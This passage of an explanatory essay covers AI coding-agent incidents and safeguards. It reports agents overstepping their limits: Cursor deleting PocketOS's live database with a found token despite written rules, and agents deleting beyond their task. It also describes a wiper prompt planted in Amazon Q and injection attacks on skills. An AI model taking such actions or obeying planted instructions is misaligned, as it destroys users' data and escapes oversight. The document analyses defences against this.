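Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring easier, give the agent the documentation it had lacked, and add a planning-only mode. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze. Replit now gives each published app its own live database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users on the Core plan can restore that database to any point in the past seven days.

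### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in an angry post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

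The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, and it found an access token in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway one delete command. The volume held PocketOS's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the whole Railway account. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so those seemed to be gone too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

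Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane on the Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and confirms the main facts in Crane's post, including the token and the command.

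Railway's dashboard already let people undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, did not. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help after losing a volume through the API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API and announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

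As at Replit, the agent was working under written rules. One prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Both incidents support Crane's conclusion that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

### A wiping instruction inside Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant, and its official extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installs in July 2025. Version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the instruction told an agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete its files and the user's cloud resources.

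Accounts differ on how far review was involved. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) states that Amazon approved the attacker's pull request without spotting the commands. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states instead that the attacker added the code directly, using an access token in the automated build system that had broader rights than it should have had. The next release then included the code automatically. A companion AWS bulletin (2025) explains that the build system could run code from a stranger's pull request and thereby expose the token.

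AWS's version is more likely because it is more specific and fits the attacker's claim to have submitted a pull request and then received powerful credentials. If it is right, nobody had to approve the harmful code. Requiring two approvals for pull requests does not stop someone whose credentials can bypass pull requests.

Amazon reported that a syntax error had stopped the code from working and that no customer's systems had changed. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, specifies that the code did run when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the assistant. The attacker claims to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning.

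Amazon's conclusion that nobody was harmed, which it based on inspecting the code, is probably correct. The consultant Corey Quinn, quoted in The Stack, objected that Amazon could not know this, because the instruction told the agent to record its deletions only on the user's own machine. That would be a strong objection if Amazon had relied on an absence of complaints instead of the code.

The "official" label was accurate, since the release came from Amazon. Users could tell from it who was responsible for fixing the problem, and Amazon did withdraw the version and publish a clean one. The label was a weaker guarantee that Amazon would be candid. Amazon's first notice, on 23 July, said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change, and only the update two days later said that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. The label gave no assurance about the contents of version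 1.84.0 or later versions. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that the software behind the official plugins could run an attacker's commands if a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it.

Anyone who read Amazon Q's new code before installing it could have seen the instruction, and a user who had approved only the previous version would not have received it. Neither precaution would have helped Lemkin or Crane, because their cases involved no such instruction.

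### Credentials and test copies

Some controls work regardless of who wrote or reviewed a tool, such as giving the agent a credential that permits only what the task needs.

Crane complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have saved PocketOS's live database, but PocketOS wanted a token for changing domains. As Abdelwahab describes them, ordinary tokens limit where someone can act, and only a separate login system for outside apps limits what they can do there. So a token for changing domains on the live site might still have been able to delete its data.

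The volunteer's cleanup skill could run with a database login that can list every table but delete only those in one designated area. A person would first have to move unwanted tables there, which takes some effort. The agent could then not delete the accountants' tax records by mistake unless it found a more powerful login, as Cursor did. Railway's MCP server reduces that risk by using short-lived tokens that it does not store on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse any tool on the server's fixed list, so Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

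Another control is a test copy of the data. Replit lacked one, and adding it was probably its most important change. At PocketOS, the agent was working in a test copy, called staging, but the token it used also worked on live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A test copy protects live data only if the two also have separate credentials.

### Deletion that people can undo

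Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it has to cover every route to the data. Railway's 48-hour window applied when a person deleted a volume by clicking a button. It did not apply when a program sent the command, as agents usually do, and as far as customers knew, a volume deleted that way could not be recovered.

The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. The tax records are harder to protect. If the skill deletes them after nobody has read them for 90 days, the accountants, who check them once a year, won't look for them until about 275 days later. A copy kept for 48 hours, seven days or even 30 days would expire before anyone missed them. Keeping copies for a full year would work, but the user installed the skill to free disk space. Moving old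 tables to cheaper storage is probably the best compromise.

Backups also protect data if the agent cannot reach them. Railway's off-site copies survived because the delete command did not apply to them. An organisation should keep at least one copy under a login that no agent has, and practise restoring it. Lemkin's experience is a good reason not to rely on the agent to judge whether a restore is possible.

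Even so, backups cannot restore changes made after the last copy, which in PocketOS's case could have been three months of bookings. They also cannot recall an email or reverse a payment.

### Confirmation of single actions

Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. If Railway had required the volume's name in the delete command, an agent able to write the command could also have filled in the name.

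The software also has to ask for approval of the right actions. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes attacks in which the assistant ran commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` without asking for approval. These commands usually search for or display text, but `find` can also delete the files it finds, so a list of safe command names is a weak basis for deciding when to ask. Even when the software does ask, people may not read the request carefully.

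### What MCP's "destructive" mark can do

The Model Context Protocol's "destructive" mark, `destructiveHint`, seems designed for this decision, but whoever writes the MCP server sets it. It is one of several hints about each tool, and it matters only for tools that make changes. Another hint, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool as changing nothing.

The specification lets an application rely on these hints only from servers it trusts, and the application must use something other than the hints to decide which servers to trust. If it bases that decision on a "community-reviewed" label, the hints are no more reliable than the label.

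An application could still make limited use of marks from strangers. It could ask the user before each call to a tool that its author marks as destructive, and ignore an author's claim that a tool is safe. A malicious author gains little by making users more careful.

Even an accurate mark is crude because it applies to a whole tool. A tool that runs any database command carries the same mark whether the agent wants to count a table's rows or delete the table. The mark also does not show whether anyone can undo the action. Railway's volume deletion would count as destructive both before and after the company added the 48-hour window. The mark would not have made a difference at PocketOS, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway's API instead of using an MCP tool.

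### SkillGuard's declared permissions

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling skills while they run, using a permission system adapted from Android phones. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists what it needs to do, such as read files or send data to the web. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which permission the action requires and checks it against the manifest. If the agent tries to run a system command, a small AI agent first reads the command and any script it uses, to find out what they would do. For sensitive actions, the user can approve once, approve for the session, or refuse.

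The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each with a harmful instruction inserted. In one version the instruction blended into the skill's normal work, and in the other it was obvious. They ran both versions with three coding agents. Each cell in this table gives the result without SkillGuard and then with it.

| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Average time per run |
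|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 92.9%, 92.9% | 258 s, 343 s |
| Codex CLI | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 97.6%, 78.0% | 190 s, 365 s |
| Claude Code | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 70.7%, 70.7% | 338 s, 193 s |
| All three | 35.3%, 20.7% | 36.7%, 18.0% | 87.1%, 80.6% | |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also increased token use by 24.7 percent (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for). Only Codex completed fewer legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, 32 of 41 instead of 40. Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop after SkillGuard blocked an action, while the other two agents often tried again.

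Pan and colleagues regard these results as a minimum because their tests automatically approved every request for a permission on the list, and a real user might refuse some. But they also wrote the manifests themselves, using the safe version of each skill. In a public registry, a hostile author would write the manifest and could request every permission the attack needed. The agents also ran on small or older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

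The failures are more informative about destructive permissions. One planted instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. SkillGuard allowed this because the skill already had permission to send email. The cleanup skill would likewise declare permission to delete tables, which would cover deleting the tax records. Pan and colleagues recommend finer limits, such as naming the websites that a skill may contact. Similarly, the cleanup skill could be limited to a list of tables it may delete.

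### Comparing what happened with the approved log

SkillGuard checks an action before it happens. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes checking afterwards as well. Its system sorts actions by whether the software running the agent can reverse them without outside help. It holds reversible changes in a buffer so that it can undo them. Irreversible actions need approval from a person or from a policy the operator has set, and a log records the request, the decision and the result.

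After a run, the system compares the data with a snapshot from before it to list the changes that actually happened. The run passes only if the operations and targets in this list exactly match those that the log records as approved and carried out. Suppose the user approves the deletion of a table called `old_tests`. If the tax records disappear too, the run fails because the log has no matching entry. It also fails if the log records the deletion of `old_tests` but the table is still there.

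Metere ran 27,000 simulations, a fifth of them normal and the rest with one of four planted faults, such as an action on the wrong target. The check made no mistakes. This shows little more than that the software implements the rule correctly, because each planted fault was designed to make D and S differ.

A second test used 9,724 requests written by AI models, about half of them intended as attacks. A version of Metere's system that combined the check with a scanner for data leaks stopped 76.3 percent of the attacks and blocked no legitimate requests. Adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour raised this to 80.2 percent, with 0.6 percent false alarms. Metere says the remaining requests were failed attempts that contained no real attack, and reports that the check caught every attack containing one of the planned faults. That is plausible, but it excludes other kinds of attack, which are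 the most likely to get through.

Metere acknowledges several limits of the check. It misses harmful content written to an approved file, and data that an agent reads and secretly sends elsewhere. It can also confuse the agent's changes with other people's, which would be a serious nuisance on a live database that customers update every minute. His tests measured detection but not the computing resources required, and taking a snapshot of a large database before every run would require a lot of them.

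The comparison also happens too late to prevent a deletion. If this system had covered PocketOS's storage, the comparison would have shown an unapproved change only after the volume was deleted, and Railway would still have needed its backups.

Metere's approval rules matter more for the cleanup skill. By default, every irreversible action by an unverified skill goes through the approval step. But if a signer the operator trusts has examined and vouched for the skill, the system automatically approves its declared irreversible actions. If the declared targets include every table in the database, the agent can delete the tax records without asking anyone. The log will record the deletion as approved, D will equal S, and the run will pass.

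## Should an approved tool get permission to delete? A worked calculation

Metere's system accepts a trusted signature as permission to delete. Whether approval should be enough depends on how often approved tools are harmful, how often agents misuse sound ones, and how much harm a wrong deletion does. Nobody has measured these quantities for a registry of agent tools, so all the inputs below are assumptions, but the calculation can still show which of them matter most.

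### The chance that an approved tool is harmful

Let p be the share of tools that are harmful before review, m the share of harmful tools that reviewers miss, and s the share of sound tools that they approve. The chance that an approved tool is harmful is then

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·s)

This example uses p = 5 percent, close to the share of skills in which Pandey and colleagues saw signs of malicious intent. It also uses m = 0.55, the miss rate in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, and s = 1, so that every sound tool passes. The chance that an approved tool is unsound is then 0.0275 / 0.9775, or 2.8 percent. One review lowers the risk from one tool in 20 to about one in 36.

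Five independent reviewers, any of whom can block a tool, would lower the chance to about 0.3 percent. If half of the flaws are hard to see, as in the earlier illustration, the chance would fall only to 1.5 percent.

The starting share of malicious skills matters just as much. Liu and colleagues confirmed malice in 0.16 percent of skills. At the high end, Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 11.9 percent to be malicious.

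| Harmful before review | After one reviewer | After five independent reviewers | After five, if half the flaws are hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.008% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 11.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Changing s makes little difference. If a single reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound tools, the 2.8 percent becomes 3.0 percent.

The weakest input is m, the share of harmful tools that reviewers miss, because the estimate comes from accidental flaws and may be too low for planted ones. If reviewers miss 90 percent of planted harm, one review lowers a 5 percent chance of such harm only to about 4.5 percent.

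### The expected loss

Imagine a business that lets an agent use the cleanup skill for a year. Let L be the cost of losing the wrong table, r the chance that the tool itself causes that loss, and q the chance that the agent causes it by misusing a sound tool. The expected loss is

L·[r + (1 − r)·q]

This calculation uses 0.0009 for r, the result for one reviewer in the cleanest registry. That value is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every harmful tool destroys the table, when many only steal passwords. The values for q (0.001) and L ($500,000) are invented. The expected loss is about $950.

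Even if perfect review reduced r to zero, the expected loss would still be $500, because the agent can pick the wrong table with a flawless tool. Making deletion reversible would lower the expected loss much further, to about $9.50, even with the same imperfect review. This assumes that a reversible mistake costs $5,000 in staff time and disruption.

| Inputs | One reviewer | Perfect review | One reviewer, reversible deletion |
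|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.0009, q = 0.001 | $950 | $500 | $9.50 |
| r = 0.0009, q = 0.0001 | $500 | $50 | $5 |
| r = 0.0009, q = 0.01 | $5,450 | $5,000 | $54 |
| r = 0.028, q = 0.001 | $14,500 | $500 | $145 |

In the last row, which uses the registry where 5 percent of tools are harmful, better review would remove nearly all of the loss. But review can only reduce r, whereas lowering L reduces the loss from both causes.

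The reversible figures depend on the restore working. If it fails one time in 20 and each failure loses the full $500,000, the $9.50 rises to about $57.

Frequent use makes q larger. If the chance of misuse in each run is 0.001 and the skill runs 100 times a year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is 9.5 percent. The expected loss is then about $48,000, and perfect review would remove only about $400 of it.

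The $950 is an average that reflects roughly one chance in 530 of losing half a million dollars, which could bankrupt a small firm. If automatic cleanup saves $400 of work a year, the permission isn't worth an expected loss of $950, or even the $500 that remains after perfect review, but it is clearly worth one of $9.50.

### Evidence on misuse and recovery

There is good evidence that q is above zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50, it went beyond the task. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all of the project's code.

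These reports can't be used to estimate q, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They are more useful for estimating L. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harms were permanent, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to undo. People probably report disasters more often than small mistakes, so the true share of permanent harms may be below 40 percent.

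Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A database would need its own version of this, and the final check would still be a person reading the list of changes.

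### The case for tiers

One careful review can benefit every later user. With p at 0.16 percent and the other inputs unchanged, a single reviewer lowers each user's expected loss from about $1,300 to $950. If 1,000 businesses install the tool, that reviewer's afternoon of work prevents $350,000 in expected losses. A tier can direct reviewers' limited time to the tools that require the most powerful permissions. It can also keep out crude attacks, such as an instruction to send passwords to a strange website, which an attacker could otherwise publish with almost no effort.

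Tiers are easiest to defend where L is small. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, agents get standing permissions based on certification or reputation. For high-stakes work, it proposes permissions that adapt to the risk.

Another argument is that asking the user about every action, the obvious alternative, works badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in its coding agent, though they reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had a research firm replace one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent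 early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But even if people caught twice as many dangerous commands when their own data was at risk, they would still miss most of them. If the measured rates applied to mistaken deletions, prompts would cut the $950 to about $820 and the automated check to about $105. Both figures would probably be higher for the cleanup skill, because the user asked it to delete unread tables.

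Expertise in reading code doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were, if anything, less careful.

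### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

If a tier removed the routine prompts, people might read the remaining ones properly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this. In the study, 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

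| How the agent asked | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested permanent deletion approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| About every action | 18.0 | 40% | 35% |
| Only when a model was unsure | 10.0 | 46% | 36% |
| According to the user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 59% |

Participants who saw fewer prompts were no more careful. The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. The exact gap is uncertain because Yan assigned some of the third group separately and people saw only the actions their own rules had left open. The sessions took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of weeks of constant prompts.

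Letting commands run freely inside a sandbox can also reduce permission prompts, without relying on a tool's label. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that this cut prompts by 84 percent.

Still, many users will not accept any careful controls. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Without a tier, those users may realistically have no controls at all, so a tier that blocks only the worst tools would be an improvement.

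### The case against tiers

The approval formula treats p, the harmful share of submissions, as fixed, but a valuable label gives attackers a reason to seek it, which could raise p. With m at 0.55, a rise from 5 percent to about 9 percent would cancel the benefit of one review, because approved tools would then be as likely to be harmful as unreviewed tools were before.

Something similar happened with privacy seals on websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman argues that certifiers who check little attract the sites that most need to look respectable. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4 percent of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known authority, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other popular sites in his sample. He took the verdicts from SiteAdvisor, a rating service he advised. Registries can draw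 a lesson about the incentive from these findings, but not an estimate of the effect's size, because the seals covered websites in the 2000s.

Attackers can also wait until a tool has earned a label of approval before they misuse it. eSecurity Planet's *4.3M Users Exposed in ShadyPanda’s Long-Running Browser Hack* describes browser extensions, some uploaded as early as 2018, that behaved well for years and earned "Featured" and "Verified" badges from Google. In mid-2024 an update let the attackers run their own code in users' browsers. A researcher quoted in Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) blamed a security model that "incentivizes this behavior".

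The other objection is that one label covers very unequal risks. Take two approved tools with the same r and q, one that formats footnotes and one that cleans databases. If the footnote tool can do at most $50 of damage, its expected loss is about ten cents, compared with $950 for the database tool. The problem is growing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found that tools that change things rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

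More detailed labels would help only up to a point. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a middle group of skills whose capabilities may be legitimate or unacceptable depending partly on the agent's authority, which no registry operator can know. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more specific label, a certificate from an outside body that caps an agent's autonomy for a particular model, set of tools and operating environment. That would fit the risk better, but someone would have to assess each combination.

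### Autonomy earned through a record

An operator could base an agent's permissions on its performance so far instead of a reviewer's earlier judgment. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes scoring an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. The score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency, and it rates the agent, not each tool.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
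|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1. It moves up only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, and it moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a fixed floor, however accurate the agent is. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so the agent can't simply ignore them the way the agents at Replit and PocketOS ignored their written rules.

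These are sensible features, but 50 actions are even weaker evidence about rare disasters than the 300 clean runs in the earlier example. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying something valuable in each action will complete 50 actions without doing so 95 percent of the time.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that if an observer starts with no idea how reliable a system is and sees it run for some period without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. Operators usually know something at the outset, so this assumption is pessimistic. But the paper also shows that when the required reliability is very high, most of the confidence has to come from what the observer already believed.

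To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below q per run, an operator needs n clean runs, where (1 − q)^n is at most 0.05. For q = 0.001, that means about 3,000 runs, or 60 of AWS's windows. A cleanup skill that runs once a week would need more than 57 years to complete them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests to reach 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000, a target used for a British nuclear plant's protection system.

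Simulation could shorten the wait. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accepts that cheaper computers make very long tests feasible, but points out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test can recognise a failure. A simulated database would have to contain something like the accountants' tax records, and the person writing the test would have to know that deleting them was wrong.

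The runs must also resemble future use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim holds only for stated users and conditions, and that a version change can invalidate it. If the runs depend on one another, 2,000 of them may contain far less information than 2,000 independent runs.

AWS's score has two further problems as a basis for granting permission to delete. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so its first promotion rests on actions that could never have deleted anything. The score also depends partly on operators, because the safety score can't exceed the percentage of proposed actions they approve. If they reject 30 percent, the safety score can be at most 70. But if they approve 97 percent out of habit, it can be as high as 97, whatever the agent asked to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software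 practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

Other proposals avoid some of these problems. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) rejects a single trust score. Its example is a trading agent that has earned the right to make small trades in a few assets but still may not borrow or transfer funds. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) keeps a separate record for each skill and requires a person's recorded authorisation for every promotion, while demotion is automatic. Under either approach, thousands of successful table listings would not count towards permission to delete, but rare disasters would still be just as hard to observe.

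For the cleanup skill, the most useful part of AWS's proposal is that the system records the state before each action so that operators can recover from a mistake. This is separate from the score. If the record includes the deleted rows, and the operator keeps it until the accountants next open their table, the $5,000 figure becomes plausible, whether the agent is on its first day or has a long clean record.
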